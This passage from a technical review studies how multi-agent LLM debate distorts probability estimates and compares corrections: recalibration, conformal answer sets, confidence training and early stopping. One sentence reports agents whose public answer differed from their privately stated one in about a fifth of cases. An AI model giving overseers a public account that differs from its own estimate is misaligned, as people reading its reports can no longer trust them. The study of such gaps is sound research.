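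The evidence of inflation is clearer when models forecast quantities that grow quickly. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for the 90th percentile of a future value, the level it has a 10% chance of exceeding. On a simulated strategy game, more capable models gave better 90th percentiles for the near future (a correlation of 0.78 between capability and score) and worse ones for the distant future (−0.57). The more capable models extended the growth too far, so they gave extreme values too much probability. The correlation did not reverse in this way for the 10th percentile.

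The same problem appeared in simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention stopped them, but not in series that grew linearly before falling. It also appeared in 1,339 records of measles seasons in US states before the vaccine. Brier scores for a single threshold did not reveal the problem. In the game, more capable models even had better Brier scores.

Longer reasoning may make this worse. More capable models tended to make worse overall forecasts of the distant future, and this link was stronger among models that reasoned at their normal length (−0.56) than among all models (−0.42). The comparison did not switch reasoning on and off in the same models, so the difference may have another cause. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning included the possibility that a currency reform would end Brazil's hyperinflation, but its forecast still followed the trend, with a median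 about seven million times too high.

When Merrill and colleagues told the models that a series showed Covid cases in a particular country, more capable models went from doing worse than less capable ones to doing better. But naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models knew how such episodes had ended. An agent in a debate might therefore supply the relevant history without changing anyone's estimate.

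Finally, an estimate can change when a panel reports it in words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models assign higher probabilities to hedging words than people do, so a person who reads "unlikely" tends to infer a lower probability than the model meant. Words are also too coarse for rare events. An agent at 1% and an agent at 10% might both write "unlikely", and a third agent that sees only their arguments can't tell that their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

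## How can the effect of length be measured and corrected?

To isolate the effect of length, an experiment has to keep the evidence fixed and follow the same panels on the same questions for many rounds. The questions also need known outcomes. Several methods exist for correcting a panel's estimates, but a correction that works after one round may fail after four.

### An experiment that isolates length

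Panels of three agents could forecast events that resolved after the models' training ended. They would use a fixed set of documents from before the outcome and have no live search, which could reveal the answer. Every panel would run for twelve rounds. Its estimates after each earlier round would also serve as the results of a debate of that length, as long as the agents don't know how many rounds remain and the program doesn't stop the debate when they agree.

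Three comparisons, crossed with one another, give eight conditions.

| Comparison | What it separates |
|---|---|
| Debate or reflection control | The influence of other agents from the effect of answering again |
| Identical or different models | Mistakes that one model repeats from mistakes that several models share |
| Shared or split documents | Repetition of known evidence from the arrival of new evidence |

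The debate and its control should start from the same round-1 answers, so that a lucky start doesn't look like an effect of debate. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* when they compared two kinds of debate. With shared starts, each question takes 276 replies.

The most informative condition gives identical models the same documents. These agents have almost no separate information to pool, so if their estimates move further toward 0 or 1 than the control's without becoming more accurate, they are probably counting the same evidence more than once.

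Every agent should give its probability for the same event in every round, with decimals, so that 0.1% isn't rounded to 0%. The experimenter should record both the probability an agent gives privately and the one in its public message, because the two may differ. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which agents privately state an answer and their confidence, and the most confident one then writes to the group. The answer in the public message differed from the private one in 20.4% of cases.

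### Five measurements for five questions

| Measurement | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Signed change in log-odds | Do the estimates rise or fall? |
| Change in distance from 50% | Do they become more extreme? |
| Spread between agents | Do the agents become more alike? |
| Brier score | Do the estimates become more accurate overall? |
| Calibration error | Do they match how often the events happen? |

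None of these measures can replace the others. If one event goes from 80% to 95% and another from 20% to 5%, the log-odds change by +1.56 and −1.56, which average to zero, even though both estimates moved 15 points further from 50%. If an event goes from 1% to 2%, it moves only one point closer to 50%, but its log-odds rise by 0.70, about as much as in a move from 50% to 67%. The spread also matters because agents' estimates can converge while their average stays the same.

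Studies should report calibration error alongside the Brier score because a debate can improve discrimination and worsen calibration at the same time, leaving the Brier score unchanged.

Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so experimenters have to limit how close estimates can get to either. A move from 99% to 100% counts as 2.3 if the upper limit is 99.9% and as 4.6 if it is 99.99%. Since many models answer "100" most of the time, experimenters should report results under more than one limit.

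### Why rare events need so many questions

A few dozen questions may be enough to show that panels move from 1% to 2%, because this takes only the estimates. Finding out which figure is right takes outcomes, and far more of them. If a panel states p₀ and the true rate is p₁, the number of independent questions needed to detect the difference is about

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

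The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If events given a 1% probability happen 2% of the time, detecting the difference requires (0.195 + 0.118)² / 0.01², or 979 questions.

| Stated | True rate | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 137 |
| 10% | 20% | 86 |
| 1% | 2% | 979 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,910 |

The formula is an approximation, and an exact test of the 1% case needs closer to 1,100 questions, all with estimates near 1%. If only one question in twenty has such an estimate, the experiment needs about 20,000 questions in total. Related questions also provide less evidence than independent ones, because fifty forecasts about one election can all be wrong together.

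Problems with a known probability would avoid much of this difficulty. If the agents get a base rate and a clue that together imply 2%, a single answer of 8% is enough to show an error. Such problems could show whether agents double count, but not whether they do so to the same extent in real forecasts.

### Keeping the first-round estimates

The easiest correction is to save the round-1 estimates and report them, with their spread, next to the final ones. This record would have been useful in the four-round debates of Wang and colleagues, in which three models answered 4,158 test questions from eight professional and scientific fields. Based on the published counts, the models ended up unanimous and wrong about 5% of the time when they agreed from the start, and 24% of the time when they disagreed at first. Flagging every question with early disagreement would have caught 80% of the unanimous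 wrong answers, but would also have flagged roughly 40% of the unanimous right ones.

Using only the first round would have lowered accuracy in some fields. On engineering questions, the majority answer was right 68% of the time in round 1 and 80% in round 4. Much of that gain may have been possible without debate, since one of the three models, DeepSeek-R1, went from 58% to 78% by revising alone. Debate did not improve accuracy when stronger models answered easier questions. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 200 general exam questions and 200 school mathematics problems. A vote on their first answers was right 94.4% of the time on the exam questions and 99.0% on the mathematics problems, compared with 93.8% and 99.0% after five rounds of debate.

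The round-1 record is no help against a misconception that all the agents share from the start.

### Recalibrating on past answers

Recalibration replaces a stated probability with the rate at which past answers given that probability were right. Jiang and colleagues tried it on three copies of gpt-oss-120b answering 4,181 olympiad-style math problems. Their stated confidence averaged 79%, but they were right 52% of the time.

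They compared two corrections, fitting each on half of the problems and testing it on the other half. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, here 4.35, which lowers a 95% estimate to 66%. Isotonic regression fits a step function, which may give neighbouring confidence levels the same corrected value but never reverses their order.

| Confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one |
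|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.278 | 0.302 | 72.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.142 | 0.242 | 72.2% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.008 | 0.208 | 72.0% |

The corrected confidence levels reflect how often the answers are right. Before correction, 75% of the answers had a confidence of at least 70%, and 59% of those were right. After correction, only 14% of the answers reached that level, and 91% of those were right.

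The last column hardly changes, because relabelling confidence levels adds no information about which answers are right. Assigning 52% to every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.250, so more than half of the improvement from 0.302 to 0.208 required no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With a different model, Gemma 4 31B, wrong answers to the mathematics problems had higher confidence than right ones more often than not. Isotonic regression cut its calibration error from 0.443 to 0.001, but the corrected confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones only 53% of the time, so it was nearly useless for deciding which answers to trust.

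### Why a correction fitted at one length can fail at another

A correction fitted on round 1 can fail in later rounds because debate changes which claims receive a given rating. Suppose that in round 1, 70% of the claims rated 80% are true, and 90% of the claims rated 95% are true. The correction therefore changes 80% to 70% and 95% to 90%. If debate then raises the first group's ratings to 95% without adding evidence, the correction will assign those claims 90%, although only 70% of them are true.

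Lin and Hooi (2025) provide an imperfect test in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*. They used the first answers of GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B to fit corrections to the models' confidence, then applied those corrections throughout a three-round debate between the two. The table shows the calibration error of stated confidence, in points, after Platt scaling, which stretches and shifts the scores to fit past results.

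| Questions | Round 1, GPT-4o mini | Round 1, Llama | Final answer, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General exams | 8.0 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | 1.8 | 3.3 | 11.7 |
| Long calculations | 2.1 | 4.0 | 22.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 8.8 | 0.5 | 10.7 |

The correction worked on the exams but failed badly on the calculations. Factors other than length could also explain the failure. The round-1 figures come from the same questions that Lin and Hooi used for fitting, which makes them look better than they should, and the system takes its final answer from whichever agent is more confident. Applying the same method to token probabilities left an error of at most 7.1 points in the final round, so stated confidence may be the less stable measure.

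When Jiang and colleagues trained a program to predict whether an agent's answer was right, the most useful input was the round in which the agent gave it. Difficulty must explain part of this, since harder problems stay in discussion longer. Whatever the cause, the same confidence level can correspond to different accuracies in different rounds, and a correction that ignores the round averages over these differences.

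Researchers can fit a separate correction for each debate length, but each correction requires resolved questions with estimates made at that length. For estimates near 1%, this takes about a thousand resolved questions with such estimates in each round, although the same questions can be used for several rounds.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Wang and colleagues fit a separate cutoff for each round. They use conformal prediction, which produces a set of answers instead of a single one. They look up the probability that the panel assigned to the right answer on each past question, then find the cutoff that about 95% of those right answers would pass. For a new question, the set contains every option above the cutoff. If it contains only one option, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person decides.

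If the new questions resemble the old ones, the set will contain the right answer at least 95% of the time on average, however overconfident the agents are. In tests, the actual rate was between 93.0% and 97.6%.

The cutoffs changed a lot during the debate. For engineering, an option needed a probability of at least 2.5% in round 1 but only 0.5% in round 4, because the panel had come to put more probability on its wrong answers and less on the right one. Keeping the round-1 cutoff would have discarded some right answers. When Wang and colleagues required the sets to contain the right answer 99% of the time instead of 95%, the sets grew with each round, often to nearly all ten options. At that level, the cutoff depends on the worst 1% of cases, in which the panel puts high probability on a wrong answer, and further debate pushed that probability higher.

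In the final round, the sets contained more than one option for 82% of the unanimous wrong answers and 32% of the unanimous right ones. A simpler rule, which flags any answer below 95%, flagged 79% of the wrong answers and 27% of the right ones. The guarantee also holds only on average. In law, the method flagged 97.5% of the unanimous wrong answers but also 95.9% of the right ones, so it passed nearly every unanimous answer to a person. In mathematics, it flagged 11% of the wrong ones.

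A conformal set is little use for a yes/no forecast because the only informative sets are "yes" and "no", and neither provides a better probability to replace a distorted 95%.

### Changing the debate itself

Before the debate, Zhu and colleagues draw ten answers from a model and start five agents with as many different ones as possible, so that the right answer is more likely to be present. For the debate itself, they train the model to state its confidence from 0 to 10 and to take other agents' confidence into account. They reward it for right answers and for confidence that matches correctness.

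The table averages their accuracy results over six sets of questions, with five agents and five rounds.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Diverse starting answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Debate loses to a vote without the two changes but beats it by about two points with them. Training questions came from four of the six sets, but trained confidence also beat the vote on the other two.

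On hard questions, training raised the chance that Qwen's confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one from 58% to 75%, an improvement that recalibration can't produce. But calibration error fell only from 0.217 to 0.153, and Zhu and colleagues don't report it for later rounds. Diverse starts also deliberately over-represent rare answers, so the round-1 vote share no longer shows how often the model gives each answer.

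Zhu and colleagues extend the martingale theorem to explain the gain. If agents give more weight to confident answers, and confident answers are right more often, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round. This result depends on the second condition, which did not hold in the Gemma panels on mathematics. There, picking the most confident agent's answer was right 36% of the time, while picking a valid answer at random was right 47% of the time. Giving more weight to confidence in those panels would pull the debate towards wrong answers.

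Agents trained to report calibrated confidence may not stay calibrated over greater lengths. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained agents that pass their findings and a probability down a chain, with each agent working on the next part of a question. They trained on two-step questions and tested on longer ones. From three steps to four, the Brier score improved from 0.190 to 0.174, but accuracy fell from 38% to 20%, and it is easier to score well on questions that a system nearly always gets wrong. Assigning the average accuracy to every answer would have scored 0.235 at three steps and 0.161 at four. The trained probabilities were therefore better than this baseline at three steps but worse at four, even though they still separated right answers from wrong ones. The agents worked in a chain rather than a debate, but the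 result suggests that calibration learned at one length may not carry over to a greater one.

### Stopping early

If long debates do harm, a system could stop once further rounds no longer help. Morandi adapts a sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each round, a judge model scores the agents' agreement from 0 to 1. The program computes the ratio between that score's frequency in debates that end right and its frequency in debates that end wrong, and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running total. It ends the debate when the total passes +2.94 or −2.94, the limits for a 5% error rate on each side, or after eight rounds.

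In simulations, the rule stopped after about 2.4 rounds, and its conclusion was right 98% of the time. These results are weak evidence about real debates, because Morandi chose the distributions of the simulated scores to produce roughly that number of rounds.

The tests with real models went differently. On school mathematics, the rule stopped debates after 1.01 rounds on average. Its answers were right 97.0% of the time, while a plain vote reached 99.0% with fewer calls. Morandi set the rule up on 40 problems, and at 99% accuracy fewer than one of those would be expected to end wrong, so the rule must have been based on very few failed debates. On the exam questions, 99.5% of debates ran to the limit of eight rounds. The judge's scores averaged 0.95 when the agents were wrong and 0.93 when they were right, so they didn't help the rule distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Morandi reasonably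 considers this a useful warning, because the problem is already visible in the 40 practice questions.

The test also assumes that each round's score is independent evidence, but agents that agreed in round 2 usually still agree in round 3. In a simulation with strongly correlated scores, the error rates rose from under 2% to about 7%.

Stopping rules also make the results harder to calibrate, because the debates that run longest are mostly about hard questions. Wang and colleagues tried stopping as soon as the conformal set contained a single answer, but their guarantee does not cover this rule. On engineering questions, 97% of the answers it accepted in round 1 were right, compared with 70% of the ten or so it first accepted in round 4. Fixing the number of rounds in advance avoids this selection and lets one correction apply to every question.
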